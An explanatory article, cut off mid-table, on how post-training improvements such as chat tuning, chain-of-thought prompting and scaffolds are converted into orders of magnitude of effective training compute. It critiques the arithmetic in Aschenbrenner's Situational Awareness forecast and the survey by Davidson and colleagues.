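# Converting "unhobbling" gains in AI into orders of magnitude of effective compute

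## Effective compute and how an improvement is converted into it

Effective compute is a unit that forecasters use to add up different kinds of progress in AI. Developers can improve a model by using more compute to train it, or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Effective compute expresses both kinds of improvement as the amount of extra training compute that would have had the same result. People can also improve a model after training, by writing a better prompt or connecting it to a web browser. Researchers have tried to put these later gains on the same scale, for example by describing a prompting trick as "worth" a tenfold increase in training compute.

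Leopold Aschenbrenner's well-known forecast relies on claims of this kind. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Part of his case rests on prompts, tools and similar additions, which he called "unhobbling" because they let a model use abilities it already has. The meaning of "worth ten times more compute" depends on how the improvement is converted into compute, which requires a few basic quantities.

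### Training compute and orders of magnitude

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A rule of thumb for language models is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule puts its training compute at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

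Quantities like this grow by multiplication, so forecasters count them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, 100x is two OOMs, and 3x is about half of one. GPT-2, from 2019, took roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and GPT-3 took about 75 times as much, an increase of a little under 2 OOMs. OOMs can be added when increases are combined, so a tenfold increase followed by a threefold one is 30x, or about 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 OOMs.

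### Scaling curves and algorithmic efficiency

A scaling curve plots a model's performance against its training compute. Researchers know most about the curve for loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of a text (lower is better). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a standard formula for it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

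E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The N term is the error from having a finite model, and the D term is the error from having finite data. Both shrink as the model and its training text grow, but more and more slowly. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the N term, and halving it again would take another tenfold increase.

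Better methods move this curve to the left, so reaching the same loss takes less compute. This reduction in compute is called algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues fitted an extended version of the formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved roughly every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Halving every 8 months is an efficiency gain of 2.8x, or 0.45 OOMs, a year.

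Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives the simplest case. If each year's methods need half as much compute as the previous year's to reach the same performance, effective compute doubles every 12 months even if training compute stays constant. A developer who uses ten times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute, an increase of about 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

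The efficiency factor is much harder to estimate than the physical one. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collects published estimates for language model training. Their error bars run from about 1.1x to 300x a year. The essay author's best guess, which also covers post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x.

Some methods save a different factor of compute at different scales, so their gains can't be represented by sliding a whole curve left by a fixed amount. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. On Epoch AI's reading of the paper's curves, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper therefore treats the gain as a function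 of compute, f(C), and a single multiplier as the value of that function at one level of compute.

### Techniques that come after the base model

Ho and colleagues deliberately exclude anything that improves a model after its initial training. That training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. If it is given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because questions often appear in lists. Post-training is all the training that follows. In chat tuning, developers train the model on example answers that people have written, then use people's ratings of its answers as a reward signal (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). In reasoning training, they use reinforcement learning to teach it to write long, useful stretches of working before it answers.

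That working is a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out on the way to an answer. It doesn't require extra training, and early users got one by asking the model to think step by step. Few-shot prompts and scaffolds also leave the model's weights (its parameters) unchanged. A few-shot prompt includes some solved examples. A scaffold is a program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions, turning it into an agent that can, say, write code, run it, read the error message and try again. The tools might include a calculator, a search engine or a browser, and developers sometimes train a model to use them.

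*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) calls all of these post-training enhancements, whether or not they change the weights. It sorts them into tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (the model makes many attempts and a vote or a second model picks one) and data (better examples for further training). Several of the techniques take little compute to set up but a good deal to run, because the model writes more text or makes more attempts. Compute used to run a model rather than train it is called test-time compute.

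### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose one technique adds 10 percentage points on a test of competition mathematics and another adds 10 points on a general-knowledge quiz. The two numbers look alike but there is no reason to think they represent the same amount of progress. Davidson and colleagues wanted a common currency for such cases and chose training compute. Their compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, takes four steps:

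1. Measure the performance p of a model with training compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Find the training compute C′ at which a model without the technique would reach p*.
4. Divide: CEG = C′ / C.

The conversion depends almost entirely on the third step, which requires knowing or guessing the scaling curve of the unenhanced model. If that curve is p = f(C), the third step inverts it, and the gain is f⁻¹(p*) / C.

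Suppose a model answers 40% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and each OOM of training compute adds 10 percentage points. If a new prompt raises the score to 50%, the prompt is worth 10x compute, because the model would have needed one more OOM to reach that score without it. If the same prompt also adds 10 points on a benchmark where each OOM adds only 5, it is worth two OOMs there, or 100x. The prompt is worth more on the second benchmark only because extra compute raises scores less there.

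When the curve is a straight line, as it is here, CEG = 10^(g/s), where g is the gain in points and s is the number of points per OOM. Because s is in the exponent, small errors in it can change the result a lot. If the true slope is 5 points per OOM, a 10-point gain is worth 100x, but an analyst who estimates the slope at 4 would get about 320x, and one who estimates it at 6 would get about 46x.

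The definition also leaves open which model's compute to vary. One can ask how much more compute the unenhanced model needs to catch up, as Davidson and colleagues do, or how much less the enhanced model needs to match the unenhanced one. The answers agree if the technique adds the same number of points at every scale and the curve is straight. But suppose accuracy climbs 15 points per OOM with the prompt and 10 without it, and the scores at compute C are 50% and 40%. The unenhanced model needs 10x more compute to reach 50%, while the enhanced model could fall back to 40% with only 4.6 times less. With ten times more compute for both, the unenhanced model scores 50% and the enhanced model 65%, and the prompt is worth 32x. Davidson and colleagues point out this ambiguity and report each gain only at the scale of the original experiment. Forecasts about larger models need the same caution,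 since a gain measured on a small model may grow or shrink on a big one.

### Ceilings, floors and flat stretches

Real accuracy curves cannot be straight for long, because no score goes above 100%. They tend to be S-shaped, rising slowly at the bottom, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. The table below uses a logistic curve, with one unit per OOM, to convert the same 10-point gain into OOMs from three starting points.

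| Score without the technique | Score with it | Extra OOMs needed | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.4 | 2.5x |
| 85% | 95% | 1.2 | 16x |
| 89% | 99% | 2.5 | 320x |

The position of the ceiling matters as much as the shape of the curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) notes that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions, so even a perfect model would miss a few, and offers a version of its scaling law with a lower ceiling. If the curve above had a ceiling of 96% and the same steepness, going from 85% to 95% would equate to about 320x effective compute instead of 16x, so a few bad answer keys can change the estimate by more than an OOM. If the enhanced model scores above the fitted ceiling, no value of C′ exists.

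A similar problem occurs at the bottom of the scoring range. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, and small models may score near that level over a wide range of compute. Krajewski and colleagues exclude runs that score less than 5 points above chance from their fits because such scores are too noisy. A technique that raises a model's score above this level can look enormously valuable only because extra compute does not raise scores in that range.

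Davidson and colleagues note that a high compute-equivalent gain (CEG) can mean either that the technique is good or that scaling doesn't help on that dataset, and the two can't be distinguished from the CEG alone. For some techniques, there is no baseline from which to calculate a CEG. For example, a browsing agent can't be compared with a bare language model, because a bare model can't open a web page however large it is. They suggest comparing one agent design with another instead, though they found little data for doing so.

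### What the conversion takes for granted

The third step assumes a known curve, and researchers disagree about how often benchmarks have one. The strongest evidence that many do comes from Krajewski and colleagues, who trained models of up to 17 billion parameters under controlled conditions. They found that the formula −log Q = A/C^α, where C is training compute, described accuracy Q on twelve benchmarks after a correction for guessing. A and α have to be fitted separately for each benchmark. When they fitted the curve to smaller runs and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, the average error was about 2 points.

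That is good forecasting, but it covered a factor of only 6.7, or 0.8 OOMs, whereas converting a claimed gain of 100x may require the curve to hold for two OOMs beyond the largest model tested. On a benchmark where an OOM of compute adds 5 points, an error of 2 points in accuracy also puts the estimated gain off by a factor of 2.5. Davidson and colleagues had trouble extrapolating with Minerva, a Google model for mathematics. A straight-line fit gave a gain of over a million on one benchmark, and they concluded that the line was probably the wrong shape.

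Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, are less hopeful. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores got worse as the models' loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to read. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since they wanted a straight line after a simple transformation and counted sudden S-shaped climbs as irregular. But they also found that one task, CommonsenseQA, scaled cleanly in one research group's set-up and went up and down in another's. A curve from another group's experiment is therefore a weak basis for step three. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise treats the parameters fitted by the usual method as specific to one model and one benchmark.

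The definition also requires a compute-optimal baseline, meaning that the developer divided C between model size and training text so that no run with less compute would reach the same score. PaLM-540B, a Google model used in several early comparisons, had too little training text for its size, so an analyst who says "you would need a PaLM-540B to match this" overstates the compute a well-planned run would need. An inefficient small model biases the estimate in the other direction.

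The conversion also depends on which models the scaling curve is fitted to. Models from different developers differ in architecture and training data as well as in compute, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that the accuracy of base models frequently fails to rise with compute across families. Careful conversions therefore use a single family. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI fits an S-curve to OpenAI's GPT series alone, reads off the compute that would match a reasoning model's score, and divides it by the compute of that model's non-reasoning counterpart. Epoch AI could not repeat this for several other families because there were too few data points. It also warns that when a gain is very large, the implied training run may be impossible because there isn't enough text in the world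 to carry it out.

### A gain on one benchmark and a gain in general

Even a perfectly measured CEG applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. More training compute tends to improve performance on most tasks, whereas access to a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues say that a 5x gain on a benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times more training compute. The people who publish a technique also tend to choose tests on which it does well, which inflates the reported gains.

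Averaging over benchmarks doesn't settle how much effective compute an improvement is worth, because the result depends on which benchmarks are included. Suppose giving a model a calculator is worth 10x on an arithmetic test and 1x, or no gain, on a reading test. The average is 0.5 OOMs, or about 3x. Adding two more reading tests lowers it to 0.25 OOMs, or about 1.8x, although neither the model nor the calculator has changed. To estimate what the calculator is worth to an AI researcher, one would first have to decide how much of the researcher's job is arithmetic.

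## What the 2024 essay counted and what it left off the scale

*Situational Awareness* compares the period from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 with the period from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He adds up the OOMs of effective compute gained between the two models, then estimates how many OOMs developers will add by the end of 2027. The two totals are about equal, so he expects another jump of similar size, which would probably take models past PhDs and other experts. The comparison is only as reliable as the totals, and neither includes a number for unhobbling.

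### The two totals

For physical compute, Aschenbrenner uses Epoch AI's estimates, which put GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He rounds the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to 2 OOMs and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to between 1.5 and 2, for a total of 3.5 to 4. Dividing GPT-4's figures directly by GPT-2's gives 3.3 to 4 OOMs, so the rounding makes little difference.

His estimate for algorithmic efficiency, 1 to 2 OOMs, relies more on judgement. He puts the trend at about 0.5 OOMs a year, which would give 2 OOMs over four years. But he points out that GPT-3 was basically a bigger GPT-2, and that GPT-4's initial training ended in 2022, according to OpenAI. That leaves perhaps two years of new methods to count, which gives the lower figure of 1 OOM.

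For the second period, he thinks another 2 OOMs of physical compute are very likely by the end of 2027, which would take a training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He calls 3 OOMs plausible, with a cluster costing $100 billion or more. He expects algorithmic efficiency to add 1 to 3 OOMs, with a best guess of about 2.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
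| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs (best guess 2) |
| Base effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs (best guess 5) |
| Unhobbling | base model to chatbot | chatbot to agent |

The third row is the sum of the first two, with the low ends and high ends added separately. The fourth row has words instead of numbers.

Aschenbrenner separates the second row from the fourth by what the improvement does. Algorithmic efficiencies produce better base models for the same compute, and unhobbling gets more out of an existing base model. The distinction is clear enough in principle, but some of his evidence for algorithmic efficiency includes both kinds of gain. For example, he says the cost of getting about 50% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, fell by nearly 3 OOMs in under two years. He starts from Minerva, which reached that score by taking a majority vote over 64 attempts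 at each problem. He estimates that the cost fell 20-fold from Minerva to GPT-4, and another 30-fold from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheap Google model from 2024. Part of that 600-fold saving comes from no longer needing the votes, and Davidson and colleagues count voting over many attempts as a post-training enhancement. The two later models had also been tuned for chat.

Aschenbrenner offers the MATH example only to show how fast methods can improve, and he warns that the cost of running a model may not track the cost of training it. The same weakness affects another of his estimates, which is based on GPT-4 costing about as much per token at launch as GPT-3 did at its launch. If developers scale parameters and training text equally, the number of parameters grows by half as many OOMs as effective compute, and the price of running a model should rise roughly in line with its parameters.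 A flat price would then suggest that better algorithms supplied about half the growth in effective compute between the two models. Aschenbrenner calls this calculation "very naive", since OpenAI may have found ways to serve GPT-4 more cheaply that didn't make training more efficient. The numbers in the second row are therefore also rough, although he includes them in the total.

### Four OOMs or five

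The best guess in *Situational Awareness* is a gain of 5 OOMs (a factor of 100,000) in four years, but the trends it states add up to only 4 OOMs (a factor of 10,000). Physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each contribute 0.5 OOMs a year. The essay doesn't show how it calculated the higher figure.

If algorithms supply 2 OOMs, which is his best guess, physical compute has to supply the other 3. That is the top of his range for compute. He called it plausible, and it requires the cluster costing $100 billion or more. Three OOMs over four years is 0.75 OOMs a year, so training compute would have to grow 5.6x a year, compared with 3.2x on the trend.

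He seems to have used 5 OOMs consistently. To show the scale, he supposes GPT-4 took three months to train and says a leading lab in 2027 could train a GPT-4-level model in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so the implied speed-up is just over 5 OOMs. With a speed-up of 4 OOMs, training would take about 13 minutes.

A more charitable calculation starts from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later essay in Aschenbrenner's series, uses that starting date and projects that the largest training clusters will grow at the same 0.5 OOMs a year. Its table has clusters 1 OOM larger than GPT-4's in about 2024, 2 OOMs larger in about 2026 and 3 OOMs larger in about 2028. August 2022 to the end of 2027 is 5.3 years, which gives 2.7 OOMs if training runs last as long as before. The choice of starting date therefore accounts for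 most of the difference.

| Assumption | Physical compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends for four years | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Compute from August 2022, algorithms for four years | 2.7 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Both trends from August 2022 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Upper compute figure, best guess for algorithms | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A total of 5 OOMs is therefore defensible on the trend only if "four years" means a little over five years. By the essay's figures, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took at least 4.5 OOMs, so 5 more would match that jump, while 4 would fall short.

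The algorithmic trend could also be too low. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gives a best guess of 10x a year, at which software would contribute 4 OOMs in four years without extra hardware. But that guess includes post-training, so using it here would also count some unhobbling.

### The figures for unhobbling

Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling the hardest of the three drivers to quantify, but no less important than the others. He lists six kinds of past improvement, two sets of results that span these categories, and three changes he expects by 2027. He gives figures for most of these, but they come from very different measurements.

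For chat tuning he cites OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which people compared answers from tuned and untuned models. For scaffolds he uses HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The SWE-bench figure comes from Devin, an early coding agent. To show how much later tuning improved GPT-4, he gives its scores on MATH and on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, and the change in its Elo rating. Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, here reflects people's votes between pairs of anonymous chatbots. METR, which evaluates AI models, supplied scores on its own set of tasks for agents.

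| Item | Figure in the essay | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chat tuning | over 100x | Size of an untuned model that people rate equally highly |
| Chain of thought | over 10x | Effective compute, on maths and reasoning problems |
| Scaffold on HumanEval | GPT-3.5 with a scaffold beats GPT-4 without one | Order of two models |
| Scaffold on SWE-bench | about 2% to 14–23% | Benchmark score |
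| Tools | none | |
| Context length | 2,000 tokens to over 1 million | Amount of text a model can take in at once |
| Later tuning of GPT-4, tests | about 50% to 72% (MATH), about 40% to 50% (GPQA) | Benchmark score |
| Later tuning of GPT-4, votes | nearly 100 points | Elo rating, likened to the gap between two models with a 50x price difference |
| Tuning, tools and scaffold together | 5% to 20% to nearly 40% | Score on METR's tasks |
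| Techniques in Epoch AI's survey | 5x to 30x | Effective compute, on many benchmarks |
| Longer thinking (future) | 4 OOMs of test-time compute, perhaps worth 3 OOMs | Training compute, by analogy with a board game |
| Learning a company's documents, using a computer (future) | none | |

Only three rows give a multiple of training compute, and each multiple is conditional. The figure for chain of thought applies to maths and reasoning. The gains in the survey by Davidson and colleagues are specific to each benchmark. The figure for longer thinking is a hypothetical about systems that did not yet exist.

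Aschenbrenner builds that last figure in two steps. At the time, he says, a model could use a few hundred tokens of connected reasoning, which he equates to a person thinking for a few minutes. Millions of tokens would correspond to months of work, and going from hundreds to millions is 4 OOMs of test-time compute. He takes the exchange rate from a 2021 study by Jones of the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 OOMs of extra test-time compute matched the effect of 1 OOM of extra training compute. Dividing 4 by 1.2 gives 3.3, which he rounds down to 3. He says "if a similar relationship held", and gives no evidence from language models that it does. The 3 OOMs is the largest compute figure he attaches to any unhobbling gain and the one with the least evidence. He compares it to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is consistent with his other estimates of 1.5 to 2 OOMs of physical compute plus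 1 to 2 OOMs of algorithmic efficiency, nearly all of which he places after GPT-3.

The chat-tuning figure is a multiple of parameters, not compute. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, a model with 100 times as many parameters takes 100 times as much compute to train on the same amount of text, so the gain would be 2 OOMs. If it is also trained on 100 times as much text, as the scaling rule in Aschenbrenner's footnote recommends, training takes 10,000 times as much compute and the gain would be 4 OOMs. Aschenbrenner doesn't choose between these. The comparison is also based on which answers people preferred, and a model can write more agreeable answers without being able to solve harder problems.

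The Elo figure is less directly related to compute. A gap of 100 points means that people prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. For scale, Aschenbrenner notes a similar gap between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, two Anthropic models whose prices differ by a factor of about 50. But a developer sets prices to cover running costs and profit, neither of which measures training compute. He doesn't claim otherwise, but a reader who has been adding up OOMs for several pages could easily add the 50x price difference to the total.

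Converting the benchmark scores into effective compute requires a scaling curve, which the essay doesn't provide. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench without a scaffold was close to zero, where curves tend to be flat and a small gain in score converts to a very large gain in compute. The HumanEval result is a little more informative. It implies that the scaffold was worth at least the difference in compute between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on that test, but the essay gives no compute estimate for GPT-3.5.

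Aschenbrenner argues that a small model with 100,000 relevant tokens in its context can outperform a much larger model with only 4,000, and he calls longer context "effectively a large compute efficiency gain". He cites a chart showing how well two Gemini models predict text as the context grows, but doesn't convert it into a multiple of effective compute.

The rows also overlap. METR's rise from 20% to nearly 40% combines better tuning, tools and scaffolds, which each have their own row, and the survey covers scaffolds and tools again. Adding up the column would count some changes twice, even if every figure were in OOMs.

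### A promise and a caveat

Near the start of the essay, Aschenbrenner introduces compute, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling, and says he will "trace the scaleup for each in units of effective compute". He does so for the first two, but when he reaches unhobbling he concedes that "it's hard to put these on a unified effective compute scale" with the others. In the caption to his main chart, he writes that it shows only the growth in base models and that unhobbling is "not pictured".

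But in the same sentence as the concession, he says the gains are clearly huge, "at least on a roughly similar magnitude" as those from compute and algorithmic efficiency. The comparison is ambiguous. If unhobbling was about as large as either driver taken separately, it would be between 1 and 4 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4, based on the table above. If it was about as large as both together, it would be 4.5 to 6. These readings differ by up to 5 OOMs, so the remark is not much use for a calculation, and he doesn't use it in one.

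He also suggests that algorithmic progress as a whole, with unhobbling included, may account for most of the gains on the current trend. This could be true even if unhobbling adds little. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each contribute 0.5 OOMs a year, any gain from unhobbling would make algorithmic progress the larger contributor. On his figures for GPT-2 to GPT-4, compute contributed more than algorithmic efficiency, so unhobbling would have to be worth more than 1.5 to 3 OOMs for algorithmic progress to come out ahead.

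Leaving unhobbling out of the total also makes it harder to use the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as a yardstick. GPT-2 was a base model, while GPT-4 reached the public as a tuned chatbot, so the jump from preschooler to high-school student includes whatever chat tuning contributed. Aschenbrenner accounts for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024) when he projects to 2027, because he expects unhobbling in that period as well. He is less careful in the chapter on superintelligence, where he describes 5 or more OOMs of algorithmic progress as "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized jump" without mentioning further unhobbling. This treats 5 OOMs of effective compute as enough for a jump that had earlier taken 4.5 to 6 OOMs plus the change from base model to chatbot.

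### How others retold the sum

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024), the abstract for a talk Aschenbrenner gave in September 2024, reprints the essay's opening summary. That summary gives rates of about 0.5 OOMs a year each for compute and algorithmic efficiency, but no rate for unhobbling, which it describes with the phrase "from chatbot to agent". Several other accounts lose this distinction.

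*Summary of Situational Awareness*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the correct range of 3 to 6 OOMs for the next four years but attributes it to growing budgets, better hardware, algorithmic gains and "scaffolding/tool-use/unhobbling". A reader would conclude that the range already accounts for agents. In the essay, agents are an addition to that range, so the summary makes the forecast look more modest than it is.

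*Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, by an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, makes the opposite error. It treats unhobbling as one of three factors that add to total effective compute and says that Aschenbrenner put its past contribution at about 2 OOMs, with very wide error bars. The prose of Aschenbrenner's essay contains no such estimate. Adding it would raise the total gain between GPT-2 and GPT-4 from 4.5–6 OOMs to 6.5–8.

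The same author asks whether the essay counts some improvements twice, because chain of thought and chat tuning may account for part of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency. The trend of 0.5 OOMs a year in language models mostly avoids this problem, since Ho and colleagues excluded techniques applied after initial training. The problem does partly affect the evidence from prices and MATH costs, because those comparisons involve models that developers had already tuned.

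The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* correctly reports the five OOMs and attributes them to computing power and algorithms. It then presents unhobbling as a "third way" in which Aschenbrenner expects AI to advance "by orders of magnitude", but gives no number for it. The article also says that developers hobble their models for safety and commercial appeal, whereas in the essay models are hobbled by default, mostly because nobody has yet given them the training, tools or memory they need.

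These mistakes are understandable, given what Aschenbrenner had promised to do. As written, the essay's 3 to 6 OOMs include only physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. He states three unhobbling gains as multiples of compute, one of them hypothetical, but adds none of them to the total. He gives the others in their original units or without a figure, and his forecast covers the change from chatbot to agent by describing what a 2027 model would be able to do.

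## Estimates taken from published benchmark results

The range of 5x to 30x in *Situational Awareness* comes from the December 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, who ran no experiments. They searched papers that introduced a technique for cases where a smaller model using it beat a larger model without it. Dividing the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's gives a lower bound on the technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG). If a model with a new prompt beats a plain model trained with nine times as much compute, the prompt's CEG is at least 9x on that test, and possibly much more.

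When no smaller model with the technique beat a larger model without it, they treated a near tie as a rough estimate, or fitted a scaling curve if the paper reported enough model sizes. If several pairs of models qualified on one benchmark, they usually kept the pair with the highest ratio. This makes sense if the gain is the same at every scale, because the highest lower bound is the most informative. If the gain varies with scale, the rule selects the result from the scale where the technique worked best.

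The figures also depend on which model sizes developers trained. Google's PaLM came in 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so comparisons within that family can only give bounds of about 8x, 9x or 67x. The survey lists a gain of "over 26x" for both few-shot prompts and a system for checking answers, but both figures come from comparing a GPT-3 model of 6 to 7 billion parameters with one of 175 billion. The matching figures are therefore not evidence that the two techniques are equally useful.

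On Epoch AI's website, Davidson and colleagues summarise the typical gain as 5x to 30x (0.7 to 1.5 OOMs) "for relevant benchmarks", under a subtitle that gives 5x to 20x. The wider range excludes tests on which a technique had no effect. Aschenbrenner repeats it but applies it to "many benchmarks". The difference in wording matters because a relevant benchmark is presumably one that tests what the technique is supposed to improve.

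### What the gains cost to run

The table gives some of the survey's results. The last column is the compute used to produce an answer, as a multiple of what the same model uses without the technique.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (training to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools) | over 20x on facts, maths and dates; over 7x on question answering; none on translation | 1x |
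| Retrieval (looking up similar text in a database) | 43x on one text-prediction set; 8–17x on another; almost none on two more | under 1.1x |
| Few-shot prompt | over 26x on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks; about 2x on two other tests | 5–50x |
| Chain of thought | over 9x on several tests, less on others | 10x |
| LATS (an agent scaffold that searches over many attempts) | over 10x on HumanEval | about 80x |
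| Verifier (a second model that picks the best of 100 answers) | over 26x on school maths problems | 200x |
| InstructGPT (chat tuning) | over 3,900x at following instructions; over 130x on some tasks; none on many others | 1x |

The CEG counts only training compute, so the middle column can overstate a technique's overall benefit by leaving out the extra compute needed for each answer. Compute per answer rises roughly in proportion to parameter count, so a 6-billion-parameter model running at 200 times its usual compute uses about seven times as much per answer as a 175-billion-parameter model that answers once. With chain of thought, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM running at ten times its usual compute uses slightly more per answer than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM answering directly.

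Davidson and colleagues estimate that Toolformer and InstructGPT required one-time training equal to about 0.1% and 0.3% of the original training compute, respectively, and that neither increased the compute needed to run the model afterwards.

### InstructGPT and the 3,900x figure

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT by tuning GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers and supplied the ratings used in reinforcement learning.

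In the test, contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to the untuned 175-billion-parameter model, even when the larger model had a few-shot prompt. The larger model has about 130 times as many parameters. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so for this pair of models, Aschenbrenner's "100x larger" means about 130 times as much training compute, or 2.1 OOMs.

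The result is fairly robust as a finding about preferences. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. Customers had written the prompts for an earlier InstructGPT model, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the comparison with prompts written for GPT-3 and got much the same result.

But a preferred answer doesn't necessarily come from a more capable model. If an untuned model responds to a request for a summary with three more requests for summaries, the contractor will mark it down however capable it is. A small tuned model can be preferred because it attempts the task. Ouyang and colleagues point out that making a model bigger doesn't in itself make it better at following a user's intent. Untuned models' ratings therefore rise fairly little with size, which inflates the CEG.

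The tasks and the training target also favoured the tuned model. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering. Reinforcement learning had optimised the model for the same kind of rating that the test used, which is why Davidson and colleagues call the metric "overly optimistic".

The tuning brought little or no improvement on standard language benchmarks, and at first it lowered scores for reading comprehension, common-sense completion and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing some of the original training text back in. A technique that lowers a score has a CEG below 1 on that task, or a negative number of OOMs, so including such tasks in an average could lower the overall estimate more than counting them as "no gain" would.

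The "over 130x on some tasks" refers to two summarisation datasets and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The TruthfulQA figure is doubtful because Ouyang and colleagues report that their tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on the test than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. If the tuned model still beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, then GPT-3 must have got worse at the test as it got bigger, and tuning contributed nothing to the 130x. Alternatively, the two comparisons may have used different versions of the test or of the tuned model.

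To get from 130x to 3,900x, Davidson and colleagues split the tuning into its two stages. They looked at how often contractors preferred each model's answers to those of a fixed reference model. Compared with GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, training on example answers raised this rate by more than a 30-fold increase in size did. Reinforcement learning then raised it by more than a further 130-fold increase did. Multiplying 30 by 130 gives 3,900. (A footnote multiplies 4 by 130 instead and gets 520, without explaining the 4.)

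Both factors are lower bounds, but their product is a lower bound only if the gain from the first stage does not shrink at untested model sizes. A model 3,900 times the size of a 1.3-billion-parameter model would have about 5 trillion parameters, while the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion. The comparison contractors made supports a factor of 130, and the remaining factor of 30 is an extrapolation.

Lifland, Becker and Campos give a lower estimate in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, an unfinished analysis for SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment. They reduce InstructGPT's gain to about 30x for an "average task", and warn that many of their numbers are guesses. Even 30x looks generous, because if tuning gave a 130x gain on some tasks and no gain on the rest, seven tasks in ten would have to benefit for the average in OOMs to reach 30x.

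### Chain of thought and undertrained baselines

The first large estimates for chain of thought come from Wei, Wang and colleagues' *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). For most of their maths tests, they gave each model a prompt with eight solved problems, showing either only the answers or the working as well. The table shows PaLM's percentage scores on their five sets of maths problems.

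| Benchmark | 62 billion, answer only | 62 billion, chain of thought | 540 billion, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 29.9 | 17.9 |
| MAWPS | 61.8 | 80.3 | 79.2 |
| ASDiv | 58.7 | 61.9 | 72.1 |
| SVAMP | 48.2 | 46.7 | 69.4 |
| AQuA | 25.6 | 22.4 | 25.2 |

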